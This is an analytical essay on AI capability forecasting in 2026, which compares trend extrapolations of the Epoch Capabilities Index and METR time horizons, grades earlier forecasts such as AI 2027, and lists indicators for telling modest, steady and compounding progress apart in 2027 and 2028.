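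This is good evidence that the rate rose when reasoning models arrived. The cause is less certain, because developers also began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months. The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight, which the test doesn't correct for. Epoch knew by 2026 that reasoning models had mattered, while a forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line.

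The test can't show whether progress is *still* accelerating. On individual measures, several curves that keep getting steeper did about as well as the pair of lines. Steady and accelerating growth hardly differ over six months. The ECI gains 7 points if it rises at a steady 14 points a year, and 7.3 if the yearly rate starts at 14 and grows by 20% a year. No benchmark could detect that difference, but after five years steady growth would add 70 points and accelerating growth 114.

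### A lucky model, a jump or a new rate

Suppose the index stands at 150 and has been rising by 14 points a year. Six months later a model scores 164, 7 points above the trend. The table shows the best score so far under three explanations.

| Months from the start | Old trend | One lucky model | One-off jump | New rate of 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 157 | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| 12 | 164 | 164 | 171 | 178 |
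| 18 | 171 | 171 | 178 | 192 |
| 24 | 178 | 178 | 185 | 206 |

After a lucky model, the record score stays flat until the old trend catches up. After a one-off jump, progress continues at the old pace from a higher level. The three explanations give the same score at six months and scores 7 points apart at twelve. Each score has an error of around 3 points, so one more model at twelve months would be suggestive at best. By eighteen months, the new rate is clearly ahead. A smaller change in rate is much harder to detect, because a new rate of 21 points a year gives the same score as the jump at twelve months and is only 3.5 points ahead at eighteen.

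This question arose with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the jump might be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't soon repeat. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. He considered both explanations more likely than a lasting change, whether from models learning general skills for long tasks or from AI making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

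Todd also specified a test in advance, but its result can be read either way. He said that if Mythos was as far ahead as it seemed, its 80% time horizon should be around 6 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours, which suggests that it was not that far ahead. That is still about three times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which is two months older, and tripling takes more than six months at the recent rate. However, without Opus 4.6's few failures on very short tasks, its horizon would have been over two hours, and Mythos would be almost exactly on trend.

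Todd's other indicators included Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) reports that Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. The slowdown is some evidence against an acceleration, but Todd had expected it in any case because there weren't enough chips to serve so many new customers.

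### How past forecasts did

Most people who made forecasts in 2025 underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups, and his own, with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

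| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

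Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or give way to the older, slower one. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. The rows of the table therefore aren't independent, since they mostly result from that one surprise. A forecaster who simply extended the newest trend would have looked very skilled on every row, but would be wrong on every row if the trend broke.

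Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median survey forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

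Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert on a different panel gave a 60% chance by 2040, counting cases where AI only provided substantial help. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it, which could take years, but hundreds of other results followed within weeks. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. Extrapolating benchmark scores wouldn't have corrected him, because nobody knew at what FrontierMath score AI would start making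 discoveries.

People who expected a plateau made the least accurate forecasts of AI capabilities. Epoch dates the start of the faster trend to early 2024, when talk of pretraining hitting a wall was common. Todd recalls that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and that Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". But most cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

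### Forecasts that proved too fast

*AI 2027* is a useful test because it made dated predictions that its authors later graded. In August 2026, they assessed that events overall had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic had about $65 billion.

The scenario did much worse on research uplift, which drives its plot. An earlier grading put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but Second Thoughts pointed out that research uplift was only 17% of what was predicted. Benchmark scores and data centres accounted for most of the 65%. The scenario predicted construction well but put automated research far too early.

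Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 also looks too fast. Amodei uses the term to mean roughly a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can carry out long projects by itself. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this forecast testable and judged it unlikely. No system available in December 2026 fits the description, though the deadline hasn't quite passed.

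Some forecasts can no longer be scored. Clark reports in *Import AI 448* that during 2026 Ajeya Cotra raised her forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of that year to 100 hours. METR can't measure time horizons anywhere near that long.

The AI Futures Project's dates have also swung widely:

- When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. The story stayed in 2027 because he still considered that the single most likely year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains.
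- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.
- In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo and colleagues had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, in his case from 5.5 months to 4. Over the nine or so doublings to a year-long task, that alone saves more than a year.
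- In November 2026, all of the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

The forecasters delayed their dates in December largely because they had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before research was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR estimated that speedup, and the result led them to move their dates earlier. Revising a forecast in light of new evidence is sensible, and they had promised to update in both directions, but their dates depend heavily on one quantity that nobody can yet measure well.

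Two influential older forecasts based on computing power were close on spending and chip prices but underestimated algorithmic progress, according to a retrospective quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to about a fourfold gain, and 200% to about a 240-fold gain.

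### The November 2026 forecasts

In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. METR's report implied a factor of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) contains new forecasts made in response, using several methods, of when a superhuman AI researcher might arrive.

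| Method | What it extrapolates or assumes | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing effect of each additional ECI point on software research | July or December 2027 |
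| Tom Davidson's toy model | A take-off driven by software alone | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only those simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The uplift method grew out of an idea in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They extrapolate the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as productive, the excess is 0.5, and three doublings raise it to 4, for an uplift of 5. They preferred this to METR's time horizon because nobody knows what horizon, if any, would let AI replace a company's engineers.

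Most of the six methods start from Anthropic's figures or from METR's reading of them, so their near agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their uplift, or if the company's slow earlier years make its acceleration look greater than it is, several of the dates move later together. The filtered model also takes the 1.7 figure as given, although METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3.

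How much the report should change someone's view depends on how surprising it was. Suppose someone gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and METR's result was ten times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. The chance then rises to about 29%, and the result would have to be 24 times as likely to bring it to 50%. The forecasters went further because they concluded that their model, and therefore the 4%, had been wrong. That is reasonable, but a model that has just failed is an unreliable basis for the next forecast.

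The February date is the least convincing. Anthropic has since put off pretraining its next frontier model until January, so a superhuman researcher there in February would have to come from models that mostly exist already. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the delay may be the start of one.

In November, Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that within a year AI would be much better than humans at almost everything. His forecast doesn't come from a formula. Patel's version was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down. In an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The questions weren't worded identically, but Christiano's timelines have clearly shortened a lot.

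His argument relies on an analogy with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and that machine learning could be next. He concedes that machine learning is messier and needs more compute for experiments, but says it also attracts more money and effort. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the result as much faster gains within a year or two. The analogy is weakest for research that a program can't easily check.

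Others who expect short timelines are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing came close by the end of 2028. Patel, who argued in 2025 that models couldn't learn on the job, now predicts AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

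Larger groups forecast later dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, so its members didn't know about METR's findings or the autumn's mathematical results. The Metaculus forecasts below date from July.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |
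| The same | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | "reasonable chance" within a year |
| Patel, autumn 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weaker test: conversation, school mathematics and an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Stronger test, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
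| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AGI exclude the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century, which the median panelist puts at about 20%. The institute's question also depends on whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, and questions about a panel's future opinion are easy to misread. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its first report after misinterpreting such a question.

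The AI Impacts date is the weakest guide to current opinion. Its median moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Sarma and colleagues note that wording the same definition differently can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. They also report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five. Most groups have been moving their dates earlier for years, which suggests they adjusted too slowly.

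If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, sceptics will probably treat the November forecasts as refuted. Zvi, in *AI #194*, compares this to Nate Silver's forecast for the 2016 US election, which gave Donald Trump a real chance when others gave him almost none. Arithmetic supports Zvi's comparison. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027, and another gives 5%. If none exists by then, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 95 to 40, or a little over two to one. If one does, the evidence favours the first by twelve to one. The absence of a superhuman AI researcher would therefore be real but modest evidence against the fast view, and much weaker evidence if the companies had slowed down on purpose.

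### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

Both sides would learn more from new observations if they agreed beforehand on what those observations would mean. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) tried this on a small scale by asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect after hypothetical test results. Sarma and colleagues propose that anyone planning for a distant AGI should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects by itself, or if more than half of AI research is substantially automated.

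The modest case in the table below assumes that the ECI rises by 6 points a year, as it did before reasoning models, and that task lengths double once a year. This would be a sharp slowdown. If the present rate holds, the index rises by 14 points a year and task lengths double every four months. In the compounding case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from four months in April 2026, and the index rises proportionally faster. Task lengths start from Mythos's 3.1 hours on METR's tasks and the roughly 16 minutes at which OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time in October.

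Modest progress should be easy to recognise by the end of 2027, but telling a steady rate from a compounding one will take longer. In 2027 the index would gain 21 points if progress compounds and 14 at the present rate, and an ordinary one-off jump could produce the same difference. The gap would be wider in 2028, when the index would gain 41 points if progress compounds and still 14 at the present rate.

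Real research tasks are the best test of whether benchmark progress matters. If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year while agents' 80% horizon at OpenAI stays near half an hour, Naam will have been right that benchmark scores and performance on real research have diverged. But the horizon depends on which tasks researchers count. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and two or three times shorter on a random selection of AI companies' internal work. A laboratory could therefore report very different trends by changing the mix of tasks.

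A speed-up at several laboratories would be the best evidence of compounding, because they couldn't all be speeding up just by catching up with each other. So far the other companies have mostly offered statements. *2027*, by The Random Archivist, reports that Google's chief executive told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases, and that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement. Neither is a measured rate of progress. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could provide one if the companies let them publish it.

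A laboratory could track research contributions by listing the main ideas behind each new model and recording who proposed them. An employer could test learning on the job without inside access by giving one copy of a model a month's work on a project, then comparing it with a fresh copy that has only the written files. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could also estimate how many researchers each company employs and how it divides its compute. They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry totals.

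| Observation | If progress is modest | If the present rate holds | If it compounds | How well it discriminates, and who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points gained | 6 a year | 14 a year | 21 in 2027, 41 in 2028 | Well for modest progress; for compounding, only in 2028. Public |
| 80% horizon on new long tasks | 10 hours by end of 2027, 20 by end of 2028 | 100 hours, then 800 | 300 hours, then more than a working year | Well, but testers first have to build enough long tasks |
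| 80% horizon on real research tasks | 35 minutes by end of 2027, 70 by end of 2028 | 3 hours, then 24 | 9 hours, then more than a working year | **Among the best.** Companies publish only summaries |
| Pace of progress at several laboratories | Below that of 2026 | About that of 2026 | 1.5 times that of 2026 in 2027, 3 times in 2028 | **Best for compounding.** Not public |
| Unaided research contributions | People supply nearly all the central ideas | Agents supply some of them; people choose the questions | Agents supply most of them and choose many of the questions | **Among the best.** Not public |
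| Learning on the job | After a month, no better than a fresh copy with good notes | Clearly better in some jobs | As quick as a new employee in most jobs | Well for AGI itself, less so for the rate. Outsiders can test it |
| Labour replaced | Little change in any occupation | Fewer workers per project in software and a few other fields | Research staff shrink first, then many office jobs | Poorly before 2028. Job statistics are public but late; company records are not |
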